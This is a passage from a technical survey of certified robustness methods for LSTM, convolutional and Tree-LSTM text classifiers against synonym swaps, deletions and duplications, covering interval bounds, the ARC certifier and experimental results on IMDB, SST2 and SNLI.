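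For the IMDB LSTM, Jia and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 1 and κ from 0 to 0.8 over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then continued training at the final values and used certified accuracy on held-out development reviews to decide when to stop. They also tried holding one or both at their final values from the first epoch. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews. The bag-of-words model averages the embeddings of a review and ignores word order.

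| Schedule | LSTM | Convolutional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and κ both grow | 62.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| ε fixed, κ grows | 43.7% | 67.6% | 46.6% |
| ε grows, κ fixed | 63.0% | 74.5% | 69.8% |
| ε and κ both fixed | 62.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that growing ε matters and growing κ does not, but for the LSTM the effect of growing ε depended on κ. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered its accuracy by nearly 19 points when κ grew. When κ was fixed, the drop was one point, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points for a sample of 1,000 reviews. The bag-of-words model shows much the same pattern, while the convolutional network lost accuracy with full-sized boxes either way.

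Full boxes hurt much more when κ starts at 0, possibly because the first epochs are then close to ordinary training. The network could settle on features with very wide intervals during those epochs, and it would already be far from certifiable when the bound gains weight. If so, the LSTM needs to train with the bound early, and the size of the boxes at that point matters less. No experiment in the paper tests this directly.

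### What certified training achieved on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with standard training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. They did not try adversarial training, because searching for an attack at every training step would have been too slow. Each cell below gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, both on 1,000 IMDB test reviews.

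| Training | LSTM | Convolutional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9% / 0.0% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 9.6% / 0.8% |
| Data augmentation | 33.0% / 0.0% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 34.6% / 3.5% |
| Certified | 64.7% / 63.0% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 68.9% |

Training on random copies helps against the attack, but almost none of the resulting model's predictions can be certified. Jia and colleagues used up to 64 copies per review with the convolutional network and still could not match the robustness of certified training.

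Results were similar on SNLI, which has shorter texts. Certified training raised certified accuracy from 2.3% under standard training to 72.7% for a bag-of-words model, and from 1.4% to 72.4% for a model with attention. Data augmentation came much closer to certified training here in accuracy under attack, reaching 68.5% compared with 75.0% for the bag-of-words model and 70.8% compared with 73.7% for the attention model. This is presumably because a short sentence has fewer altered versions, so the random copies used in augmentation miss fewer of them.

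Certified training also changed the kind of error the network made. Jia and colleagues looked at development reviews that the convolutional network classified correctly until the attack altered them. With standard training, the network had been more than 70% confident in the right answer before the attack in 92% of these cases, compared with 14% with certified training. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the network had already been unsure, as expected from an objective that rewards wide margins. Changing many words also no longer helped the attack much, since it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

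But certified training can favour relying on words that have no substitutes. The lists of substitutes cover a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and a word outside it has no substitutes, so its box has zero width. Jia and colleagues noticed that training strongly favours basing the answer on such words, and they deleted these words from every review. However, 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no substitutes either, so training still favours relying on them, though less strongly.

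The LSTM certified fewer reviews than the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and so cannot tell "not good, but funny" from "not funny, but good". Ignoring order loses little in a long review, because sentiment there depends heavily on which words occur. The bag-of-words model also has a short computation, so the intervals have few steps in which to widen.

An LSTM can still learn to remember under certified training, at least over a few words. The LSTM that reached 100% certified accuracy on the artificial first-and-last-word task needed a different schedule from the one for reviews. It trained for 50 epochs on the ordinary loss alone, 50 more while ε rose to 1 and κ to 0.5, and then 17 at those values. Jia and colleagues found that without starting on the ordinary loss, training got stuck in poor solutions.

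That is good evidence that gates can learn to protect a memory from edits, but weak evidence about long reviews. The length of the artificial sequences, at most ten words, is only part of the reason. Their middle words also carry no information, so the network loses nothing by keeping them out of its memory. In a review, the words with synonyms are often the ones that show the sentiment. A classifier has to let "dull" or "gripping" into its memory, along with the box around each one.

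### The price in accuracy and time

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, certified training lowered clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered texts, from 89% to 81% for a convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for a bag-of-words model on SNLI. The LSTM figures come from later papers. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB and measured 89.1% with standard training and 77.6% with certified training. Zhang and colleagues report 76.8% for a bidirectional LSTM trained with the method of Jia and colleagues. Certified training therefore lowers the LSTM's accuracy by about 12 points, compared with 8 for the convolutional network.

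The certified convolutional network was right on only 86% of the reviews it had trained on, which is below the standard network's accuracy on new reviews, so overfitting does not explain its lower accuracy. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that such a large perturbation set may act like noise in the training data, though they note that a big enough network should be able to fit noisy data anyway. They also name better optimisation and tighter bounds as possible remedies.

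The weight κ gives some control over the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues varied its final value from 0.01 to 1 for the convolutional network and could get much higher accuracy under attack by giving up some clean accuracy.

The effect on training time is less clear. Jia and colleagues found that an epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, across all their architectures. Yang and colleagues measured a similar slowdown for convolutional networks on two larger datasets, but a much greater one for LSTMs. On IMDB, an epoch took 48 minutes with certified training and 1 minute with ordinary training. On the 640,000 training reviews of Yelp-5, it took 610 minutes and 6 minutes. The gap between the two papers may come from the software. Standard libraries run a whole ordinary LSTM as one optimised operation, whereas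 an interval LSTM usually has to process the text step by step. If Jia and colleagues also timed their ordinary LSTM in step-by-step code, both measurements could be right, and anyone comparing with an optimised LSTM should expect the larger slowdown.

### Robust but unproved

Huang and colleagues used perturbation sets small enough to enumerate, so they could measure robust accuracy exactly, which nobody can do for the IMDB reviews. They trained networks with one convolutional layer on SST2 and on AG News, which contains news articles in four categories. An attacker could swap words for synonyms or replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, up to three times on SST2 and twice on AG News. Even within these limits, one SST2 sentence had 1,436,026 versions with typos.

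Their objective has the same two terms, with a final weight of 0.75 on the bound, which they compute from the convex hull described earlier. For each experiment, the table gives the percentages for clean accuracy, accuracy under the HotFlip attack, and robust accuracy computed by enumeration.

| Experiment and measure | Standard | Data augmentation | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
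| SST2 typos, clean | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST2 typos, HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SST2 typos, robust | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST2 synonyms, clean | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST2 synonyms, HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| SST2 synonyms, robust | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News typos, clean | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| AG News typos, HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
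| AG News typos, robust | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

Certified training gave the highest robust accuracy in all three experiments. Its lead was very large for typos in SST2 and small for synonyms, where the perturbation sets were much smaller (at most 5,136 versions of a sentence). Enumeration found typos that HotFlip missed. One of them changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which changed the prediction from negative to positive.

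The convolutional network in the synonym experiment was more robust than interval bounds could prove. Zhang and colleagues later compared it with an LSTM trained through ARC, their method for certifying LSTMs against several kinds of edit. With up to three synonym swaps on SST2, the LSTM had a certified accuracy of 73.3%, against 44.5% for the convolutional network. But enumeration showed that the convolutional network was nearly as robust, with a robust accuracy of 76.5% against the LSTM's 77.9%. (The text of the paper gives the gap in robust accuracy as 3.4 points, but the figures in its table differ by 1.4.) Zhang and colleagues copied the convolutional network's figures from the earlier paper and did not retrain it, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gap between the two networks.

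Two features of the older method probably account for more. With three edits allowed, the convex hull includes points where a single word has moved three times the distance to its synonym, and the bound has to hold there too. The word vectors were also frozen, so training could not bring distant synonyms closer together. In the typo experiments, by contrast, the letter embeddings changed during training, and Huang and colleagues found certified accuracy close to the robust accuracy.

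### Moving the words before drawing the box

The learned layer of Jia and colleagues addresses the problem of distant synonyms. It takes the fixed vector $\phi^{\text{pre}}(w)$ of a word and computes

$$\phi(w) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(G\,\phi^{\text{pre}}(w) + g\right),$$

where the matrix $G$ and the vector $g$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network draws its boxes around the results.

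For example, if two synonyms have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box is the whole unit square, though the words sit at two opposite corners. If the layer outputs the sum and difference of the two coordinates, the words become (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the box around them has no width in the second coordinate. If we instead draw the box first and push it through the same layer with the interval rules, the second coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 before the ReLU and from 0 to 1 after it.

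When Jia and colleagues applied the layer before drawing the boxes, a convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development reviews. When they removed the layer or drew the boxes first, they could get the same kind of network no higher than 52.2%.

They also measured the box for each word with substitutes. They divided its width in each coordinate by the vocabulary's spread in that coordinate, so that shrinking all the vectors would not count as an improvement, and then averaged the results. Certified training made the box narrower than the original vectors did for 78.2% of the words, compared with 54.5% for standard training, which is little better than chance.

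Huang and colleagues also found evidence that the word vectors matter. They replaced their standard vectors with ones that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For an ordinarily trained network and one permitted swap, the number of examples they could certify rose by up to 33.2%, while clean accuracy fell slightly.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, turned that observation into a loss of its own. For a word $w$ with substitutes $A(w)$, they minimise

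$$\sum_j \max_{w' \in A(w)} |\phi(w)_j - \phi(w')_j| \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\left(\lVert \phi(w) - \phi(n_m) \rVert_1,\; \alpha\right) + \alpha.$$

The first term adds up how far the box reaches from the word in each coordinate. For "movie" and "film" in the made-up embeddings, it is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Since a narrower box can never give wider intervals later in the network, reducing this term can only tighten the bounds. On its own, it would pull whole chains of synonyms together until "good" and "bad" met, which is the same problem as giving interchangeable words a single embedding. The second term prevents this by pushing $w$ away from any of $M$ randomly chosen words $n_m$ that is less than α away, with distance measured as the sum of the coordinate differences.

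Adding this loss to interval training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST2, in half the usual number of epochs. The comparison is fair because Wang and colleagues tuned their own version of interval training and used the same network with and without the loss. They also reached 72.37% on IMDB by training the embeddings this way and then giving the rest of the network one epoch of ordinary training. They stopped there because more ordinary training lowered certified accuracy. Much of the effect of certified training on this kind of network therefore seems to occur in the first layer.

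These figures are for convolutional networks, in which an interval passes through only a few layers after the embeddings. Yang and colleagues trained LSTMs with a similar loss but no bound. On IMDB, their LSTM had a clean accuracy of 87.2% and an accuracy of 78.8% to 79.7% under four attacks, compared with about 68% for the LSTM with interval training. They did not compute certificates, so their accuracies under attack are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Narrower boxes at the input should improve an LSTM's certificates too, but its recurrent weights can still widen the intervals at every later word.

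## How can a guarantee cover inserted, deleted and duplicated words?

Jia and colleagues give each position in a text its own box. This works for synonyms because swapping a word leaves the others in place, but deleting or inserting a word moves every word after it. In the earlier example, "to the movie", an attacker may delete "to" or "the" but not both, and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". The first position can then hold "to" or "the", the second can hold "the" or any of the three nouns, and the third can hold a noun or nothing. One box per position covers all 32 combinations of these words, including "the the film" and "to movie movie", although the attacker can produce only nine strings.

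The boxes get wider as the limits rise. With up to two deletions and two duplications, a box in the middle of a review has to contain the original word, the two words before it and the two words after it. Training cannot do much to narrow such a box. It can bring "film" closer to "movie", but almost any two words can appear next to each other, so narrowing these boxes would require pulling the whole vocabulary together.

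The convex hull that Huang and colleagues draw around a whole sentence can't cover these edits, because it requires subtracting the original sentence's vector from the edited one's, and the two must have the same length. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, extended the hull to other edits that preserve length, such as swapping two adjacent letters. They handled insertions and deletions with a search, which gives no guarantee. Neither hull works for LSTMs. A year later the same three researchers removed both restrictions with ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification).

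### Rules for editing a text

ARC specifies its perturbation sets in a small language that Zhang and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper. Each rule in this language has a *match function* $\varphi$, which picks out the stretches of text the rule may change, and a *replace function* $f$, which lists the possible replacements. Each rule also has a limit $\delta$ on how many times the attacker may use it. In ARC, every rule replaces a fixed number $s$ of words with a fixed number $t$.

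| Edit | Matched words | Replacement | $s$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word | the | (nothing) | 1 | 0 |
| Substitute a synonym | movie | film, movies | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate a word | pretty | pretty pretty | 1 | 2 |
| Swap two neighbours | to the | the to | 2 | 2 |
| Drop "one of" | one of the most | the most | 4 | 2 |

An insertion is a rule that replaces some text with a longer version of itself. For example, a rule can replace a letter with the same letter followed by one of its neighbours on the keyboard, which imitates a typing error.

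The attacker produces each text in the perturbation set by choosing non-overlapping stretches of the original that match the rules, up to each rule's limit, and replacing them all at once, so no rule can apply to the output of another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "This house is nice" with two rules, one that swaps adjacent vowels and one that replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant". The set contains "This huose is pleasant", but the vowels inside "pleasant" stay in order because that word was not in the original. An attacker can also double "pretty" or replace it with a synonym, but cannot double it and then replace one of the copies.

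A few rules can define a very large set of texts. For a text of 300 characters, Zhang and colleagues counted more than 20 billion versions with up to four deleted letters and one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. Their rules for words are narrower. The stop-word rule covers only "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of", and the synonym rule replaces a word only with its closest synonym in a paraphrase database, provided the part of speech matches.

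### Counting edits while reading

Because the replaced stretches never overlap, we can build any edited text in one pass over the original from left to right. At each point we either keep the next word or apply a rule to the next few words. Two edited texts that begin in the same way also lead the LSTM to the same state, so it need not read the shared beginning twice. (The "state" here means the hidden state and the memory cell together.)

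ARC organises this pass as a table. Let the original text be $x_1 \dots x_n$, and let $e$ be a list of counts recording how many times each rule has been used so far. The entry $H^e_{i,j}$ contains every state that the LSTM can reach under three conditions:

- The first $j$ words of the original have been dealt with.
- The edited text so far has $i$ words.
- The edits used so far are exactly those in $e$.

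The table starts with $H^{0}_{0,0}$, which contains only the LSTM's initial state. Zhang and colleagues fill in the rest with the recurrence

$$
\begin{aligned}
H^{e}_{i,j} ={}& \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^{e}_{i-1,\,j-1} \,\} \\
&\cup \bigcup_{k} \{\, \mathrm{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k(x_{j-s_k+1} \dots x_j),\; h \in H^{e-1_k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k} \,\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line covers texts that keep the word $x_j$. The second covers texts in which rule $k$ has just replaced the last $s_k$ words of the original with a string $z$ of $t_k$ words, and the union is over the rules that match there. The notation $e - 1_k$ means the same counts with one fewer use of rule $k$, and $\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h)$ is the state after reading all of $z$ starting from the state $h$. If $z$ is empty, as after a deletion, the state stays at $h$.

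Every edited text ends with either an untouched word or a replacement, so the two lines cover every case. By induction on the length of the text, the table contains exactly the states that the permitted texts produce. The final states are the entries with $j = n$ for every list of counts within the limits.

Many entries are empty. Each use of rule $k$ changes the length by $t_k - s_k$, so the position in the original and the edit counts determine the length of the edited text:

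$$i = j + \sum_k e_k\,(t_k - s_k).$$

Each position $j$ therefore has at most one non-empty entry per list of counts. For example, if two rules each have a limit of two, there are nine lists of counts, so each position has at most nine non-empty entries.

The counts also solve the earlier problem of limiting the number of substitutions in a network that reads one word at a time. Zhang and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues used a similar table in 2020, which is the special case of ARC where every edit is a substitution.

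### "To the movie", step by step

For the nine-string example, ARC's table has the following non-empty entries, shown here with the strings that lead to their states.

| Original words read | Deletions | Replacements | Edited length | Strings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (empty) |
| to | 0 | 0 | 1 | to |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0 | (empty) |
| to the | 0 | 0 | 2 | to the |
| to the | 1 | 0 | 1 | the; to |
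| to the movie | 0 | 0 | 3 | to the movie |
| to the movie | 1 | 0 | 2 | the movie; to movie |
| to the movie | 0 | 1 | 3 | to the film; to the movies |
| to the movie | 1 | 1 | 2 | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

The entry after "to the" that holds two strings uses both lines of the recurrence. The string "the" comes from deleting "to" and then keeping "the", while "to" comes from keeping "to" and then deleting "the". Neither string can lose another word, because only one deletion is allowed.

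The last four rows are the four groups of final states, containing one, two, two and four strings. Reading the nine strings separately would take 21 LSTM steps. Sharing common beginnings cuts this to 12. For example, "to the movie" and "to the film" both continue from the state after "to the".

Sharing beginnings isn't enough for a long text. The strings "to" and "the" are in the same entry but lead to different states, so the LSTM has to process every possible continuation from each state. Each further edit multiplies the number of states.

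### Replacing the sets with boxes

To stop this growth, ARC keeps one box per entry instead of a set of states. It puts the possible replacements for a word in a box, passes boxes through the LSTM with the interval rules of Jia and colleagues, and uses a join wherever the recurrence has a union. In the example, one box holds the states after "to" and after "the", and another holds the embeddings of "film" and "movies". A single interval step from these two boxes covers all four strings in the last row. The whole example takes seven interval steps, each needing about as much computation as two ordinary steps. This is no improvement on the 12 ordinary steps, so ARC saves computation only on longer texts.

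The result is sound because the word boxes, the interval steps and the joins never leave out a state. If each earlier box contains all the states in its entry, the next box does too. By induction, the final boxes contain the final state of every permitted text.

The boxes add states that no text produces. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and equals (0.5, 0.3) after "to" and (0.2, 0.1) after "the". The join of these two states is the rectangle [0.2, 0.5] × [0.1, 0.3], which also contains (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1). If a gate at the next word depends on the first coordinate minus the second, the two texts give differences of 0.2 and 0.1, but the rectangle gives the interval [−0.1, 0.4]. The gate's bounds therefore allow for a negative difference, which neither text can produce.

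ARC joins only texts that have reached the same point in the original and used the same number of each kind of edit, so the same continuations are open to all of them. If it merged texts with different counts, it would have to give them all the largest remaining allowance, and the boxes would cover texts that exceed the limits.

ARC also joins the final boxes before it computes the score, which can make a proof fail unnecessarily. Suppose two groups have the final states (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1), and the score for the correct answer is the first coordinate minus the second. Both scores are positive, but the joined box allows a score of −0.1. Bounding the score for each group separately would avoid this loss, and the few extra runs of the small output network would take little computation compared with reading the text.

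Replacing several words also loses some detail, because each position gets its own box. If a rule could replace "the movie" with "a film" or "these films", the boxes would also cover "a films" and "these film".

### The cost of a certificate

Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of LSTM steps grows in proportion to the length of the text times the number of rules times the product of the rules' limits. For fixed rules and limits, the number of steps is therefore linear in the length.

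With a limit of two synonyms and two duplications, each position has nine entries. Keeping the word takes one interval step in each entry. Six entries also allow a synonym at this position, which takes another step, and six allow a duplication, which takes two. The total is at most 9 + 6 + 12 = 27 interval steps per word, or about as much computation as reading the text 54 times in the ordinary way. A sentence of twenty different words with one synonym each has 36,711 edited versions under these limits.

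If both limits rise to five, the number of versions rises to about 123 million, while the number of interval steps per word rises only from 27 to 126. Adding new kinds of edit adds more computation, since each new rule multiplies the number of entries by its limit plus one. Five rules with a limit of two each would need 243 entries per position.

### Reading backwards, and attention

For the backward pass of a bidirectional LSTM, ARC reverses the text and all the rules. Writing $x^R$ for $x$ with its words in reverse order, the reversed rule is

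$$\varphi^R(x) = \varphi(x^R), \qquad f^R(x) = \{\, z^R : z \in f(x^R) \,\}.$$

The rule that turns "one of the most" into "the most" becomes one that turns "most the of one" into "most the". ARC then fills in a second table the same way as the first.

The boxes for the two directions do not record which edits belong together, so the proof has to hold even if the forward state comes from a text that lacks "to" and the backward state from one that lacks "the". The bounds are looser than they would be if the certifier could match the two passes text by text.

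Certifying a classifier that uses attention, or that averages the hidden states, requires a box for the state after every word of the edited text. Zhang and colleagues show that collecting all the table entries with the same edited length $i$ misses some of these states. For example, suppose the text is "to the" and a rule swaps neighbouring words. The table contains the state after "to" and the states after both words in either order. It has no entry for the state after "the" alone, because it only records the LSTM's state when a replacement is complete. A network with attention would use that state when it reads "the to", so a certificate that omits it would not be sound.

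ARC therefore also records the state after each word inside a replacement. This multiplies the amount of computation by at most the length of the longest replacement. Duplication needs no extra states. In "pretty pretty", the state after the first "pretty" is the same as the state for the text without the duplicate, which is already in the table.

Attention also brings back part of the problem with shifted words. The box for the tenth state has to cover the state after ten words of every permitted text, and the tenth word may differ between texts. The effect may be milder than for embeddings, since a hidden state summarizes everything read so far and neighbouring states can be similar. Zhang and colleagues do not measure this effect separately.

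### Training with edit limits

Zhang and colleagues trained on ARC's loss bound with the same kind of gradual schedule as the earlier method for synonyms. For the LSTMs on SST2, they raised the weight on the bound and enlarged the synonym boxes over 16 epochs, then trained for eight more at the final values. Deletions and duplications cannot be phased in by enlarging a box, because the edited text contains only original words. Training includes them at full strength from the start, though the weight on the bound is small at first.

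Limiting the number of edits a guarantee covers can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to robust training. Zhang and colleagues used ARC to train a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, and its clean accuracy was 87.7% with a limit of one substitution and 86.3% with a limit of two. A network trained with the older method of Jia and colleagues reached 76.8%. Certified accuracy under the two limits was 77.8% and 71.0% for the ARC network, against 67.0% and 64.8% for the older network when ARC certified it. The comparison favours ARC because the older network had been trained to withstand far more substitutions, but it shows how much accuracy a designer can keep by protecting against only one or two edits.

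### How far the certificates reach

Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on SST2 against up to two duplications and two synonym swaps. They then tested it without retraining, raising both limits together from one to five. They computed robust accuracy by enumeration only up to a limit of three, because beyond that there were too many versions to check. All figures are percentages.

| Limit on each edit | After HotFlip attack | Robust | Certified |
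|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 63.7 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 67.9 | – | 45.0 |
| 5 | 67.6 | – | 41.7 |

With a limit of five, the largest perturbation set contained about 10¹⁰ texts, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. Certifying the whole test set took an average of 3.6 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Most of the fall in certified accuracy, at least up to a limit of three, comes from looser bounds. Between limits of one and three, robust accuracy fell by 5.4 points and certified accuracy by 14.2, so the gap between them grew from 3.6 points to 12.4. With a limit of five, robust accuracy is between 41.7% and 61.9%. It cannot exceed 61.9% because the larger sets contain all the texts in the smaller ones. The network had trained against only two edits of each kind, so nothing in its training encouraged tight bounds for five.

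The certified accuracies in this experiment are probably too low. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, reports that the original program included some texts with three duplications when the limit was two. The certificates were still sound, since they covered more texts than necessary, but the extra texts loosened the bounds. Correcting the code raised certified accuracy at a limit of two from 55.4% to 58.7%, while robust accuracy stayed at 64.0%, so the gap between them shrank by over a third. The published curve shows the old value at that point, so its other points presumably come from the old code too. Nobody has published corrected values for the other limits.

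Duplication is also a particularly hard case. An attacker can duplicate any word but can delete only a few common ones, so duplication allows many more versions of the same sentence. It also lowered accuracy more in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments with convolutional networks. Raising the limit on duplications from one to four reduced the robust accuracy of their best network by 11.4 points, while the same change in the limit on deletions reduced that of the corresponding network by 1.1 points. For an LSTM trained against both stop-word deletions and synonym swaps, raising the limit on each from one to three lowered certified accuracy only from 75.2% to 72.2%, and robust accuracy from 77.6% to 76.0%.

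The gap between robust and certified accuracy was slightly larger for bidirectional LSTMs than for ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three pairs of edits (deletions with synonyms, duplications with synonyms, and deletions with duplications), allowing up to two of each edit. The gaps were 5.6 to 6.6 points for the bidirectional networks and, with the corrected figure, 4.5 to 5.3 points for the ordinary ones. Treating the two directions as independent would widen the gap, but the networks were trained separately, and differences of about a point could have other causes.

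### Edits made for film reviews

Stop words and synonyms are general-purpose edits, but the language also lets a designer write rules for one kind of text. Zhang and colleagues looked for common phrases in the film reviews used for training and wrote four rules, each with a limit of one:

- Exchange "this is", "this 's", "it is" and "it 's" for one another.
- Exchange phrases such as "the movie", "this film" and "a film" for one another, and do the same for plurals such as "these movies".
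- Delete "one of" from "one of the most" or from "one of the" followed by a word ending in "-est".
- Duplicate a question mark or an exclamation mark.

They also allowed up to two synonym swaps. These five limits give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 entries per position. Using a separate box for each position of a phrase adds no unwanted phrases here, because each list contains every combination of its first and second words. For example, the box for "the", "this" and "a" followed by the box for "movie" and "film" covers exactly the six singular phrases on the list.

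The researchers wrote fast code for deletions, duplications and synonyms that made full use of the graphics processor. For the film-review rules, they used a slower, general program that accepts any user-defined rules.

An ordinary LSTM on SST2 had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and, under these edits, a robust accuracy of 71.0% and a certified accuracy of 21.0%. With ARC training, the figures were 82.3%, 77.1% and 74.2%. Training raised robust accuracy by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two, and ARC could prove nearly all of the trained network's robustness.

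The gap of 2.9 points is smaller than for any of the three general pairs of edits, even though this set has more rules. This is probably because the rules seldom apply. Many sentences contain neither "one of the most" nor an exclamation mark, and a rule that matches nothing adds no states to the table. The ordinary LSTM's certified accuracy also supports this explanation, since ARC could certify at most 4.6% of sentences for that model under the general pairs. The difficulty of certifying a perturbation set thus depends less on the number of rules than on how often they match and how far each edit moves the hidden state.

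## How does the method work on Tree-LSTMs?

In an ordinary LSTM, an edit affects every state that comes after it, whereas in a Tree-LSTM, an edited word affects only the states of the phrases that contain it. Zhang and colleagues extended ARC to Tree-LSTMs and trained them on the parse trees that come with SST. Tai and colleagues had already reached 51.0% accuracy on SST's five labels with a Tree-LSTM, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary LSTM.

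### From two children to a parent

The trees are binary, so every phrase has two parts, and only the leaves hold words. At a leaf, the network runs one ordinary LSTM step on the word, starting from a state of zero. At a parent, it has no new word to read and combines the hidden states $h_1, h_2$ and memory cells $c_1, c_2$ of the two children. It needs five weighted sums, one for each $k$ among $i$, $f_1$, $f_2$, $o$ and $u$:

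$$
\begin{aligned}
a^k &= U_{k,1}\,h_1 + U_{k,2}\,h_2 + b_k\\
i = \sigma(a^i), \quad f_1 &= \sigma(a^{f_1}), \quad f_2 = \sigma(a^{f_2}), \quad o = \sigma(a^o), \quad u = \tanh(a^u)\\
c &= i \odot u + f_1 \odot c_1 + f_2 \odot c_2\\
h &= o \odot \tanh(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

All these operations already have interval rules, which Jia and colleagues used for the ordinary LSTM. The parent's box therefore comes from

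$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu(a^k) &= U_{k,1}\,\mu(h_1) + U_{k,2}\,\mu(h_2) + b_k\\
r(a^k) &= |U_{k,1}|\,r(h_1) + |U_{k,2}|\,r(h_2)\\
[c] &= [i] \otimes [u] + [f_1] \otimes [c_1] + [f_2] \otimes [c_2]\\
[h] &= [o] \otimes \tanh([c])
\end{aligned}
$$

with the gates' intervals computed from the sums as before. By the same induction as for sequences, but from the leaves up, the box at the root contains every possible final state.

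An ordinary LSTM applies one forget gate to everything it has read so far. In the Tree-LSTM, Tai and colleagues gave each child its own forget gate so that a parent could, for example, drop the memory of a noun phrase and keep that of a verb phrase. This could also help certification, because the network can forget a phrase that has wide interval bounds and still keep the phrase next to it.

However, each forget gate depends on both children, so an edit in one phrase can widen the range of the other's contribution. Suppose, as a made-up example with one-number states, that "the" has memory 0.5, "movie" has hidden state 0.1 and memory 0.2, and its substitute "film" has hidden state 0.3 and memory 0.6. The forget gate for "the" is $\sigma(1 - 5h_2)$, where $h_2$ is the noun's hidden state, the forget gate for the noun is always 0.9, and the input gate is 0. The parent's memory is then 0.491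 for "the movie" and 0.729 for "the film". The interval rules give [0.369, 0.851], which is about twice as wide as the true range, because they combine the gate value for one noun with the memory of the other, although no single text gives both.

### Three edits to a tree

ARC's rules for trees cover the same general-purpose edits as its experiments on sequences:

- To substitute a synonym, replace the word at a leaf.
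- To duplicate a word, turn its leaf into a parent with two leaves, each holding that word.
- To delete a stop word, remove its leaf and move the leaf's sibling up into the parent's place. The sibling may be a single word or a whole phrase.

Zhang and colleagues' program for trees handles only these three edits. Longer replacements are harder to define on a tree because the matched words may not form a phrase. For instance, in "one of the most", a parser may attach "one" to a long phrase that starts with "of", so "one of" is not a subtree.

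### Sharing the edits between two phrases

ARC records how many edits of each kind it has used up to each word in a sequence, or inside each phrase in a tree. Let $H^e_v$ be the set of states that the network can reach at node $v$ when the phrase below it contains exactly the edits counted in $e$. At a leaf with the word $x$, at most three of these sets are non-empty. One holds the state for $x$ itself, another holds the states for its synonyms, and the third holds the state from merging two copies of $x$.

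At a parent with children $v_1$ and $v_2$, the edits may fall in either phrase, so ARC tries every way of dividing them:

$$
H^{e}_{v} = \bigcup_{e' + e'' = e} \{\, \mathrm{TreeLSTM}(h, g) : h \in H^{e'}_{v_1},\; g \in H^{e''}_{v_2} \,\}.
$$

If $e$ is one deletion and one substitution, there are four ways to divide them: both on the left, both on the right, or one on each side in either order. Every pair of states in the formula belongs to a real edited tree, because an edit in one phrase doesn't restrict the edits in the other once the counts are fixed. This isn't true of pairs of states from the two passes of a bidirectional LSTM.

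The formula doesn't cover a phrase whose words are all deleted. Suppose a tree groups "to the movie" as "to the" and "movie", and the attacker may delete two stop words. Deleting "to" leaves "the" as the left child. Deleting "the" as well leaves no left child, so "movie" has nothing to merge with and has to take the parent's place.

Zhang and colleagues call a subtree *deletable* if it contains only stop words and no more of them than the deletion limit. If the left child is deletable and has $m$ words, ARC adds the states

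$$
H^{e - m \cdot 1_{\mathrm{del}}}_{v_2}
$$

to $H^e_v$, where $1_{\mathrm{del}}$ stands for one deletion. These are the states of the right child with $m$ fewer deletions. The same rule applies with left and right exchanged, and it also covers the ordinary deletion of a single stop word, where $m = 1$.

As with sequences, ARC replaces the sets with boxes, one for each node and list of counts, and the unions with joins.

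### A three-word tree

A parser would normally group "to the movie" as "to" and "the movie". In this example, the attacker may delete at most one of "to" and "the", and replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" at most once. ARC starts with four leaf boxes, one each for "to", "the" and "movie", and one for "film" and "movies" together. It then computes the boxes for the two parent nodes, "the movie" and "to the movie".

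| Node | Deletions | Replacements | Strings covered | Source of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the movie | 0 | 0 | the movie | merge |
| the movie | 0 | 1 | the film; the movies | merge |
| the movie | 1 | 0 | movie | copy from the leaf |
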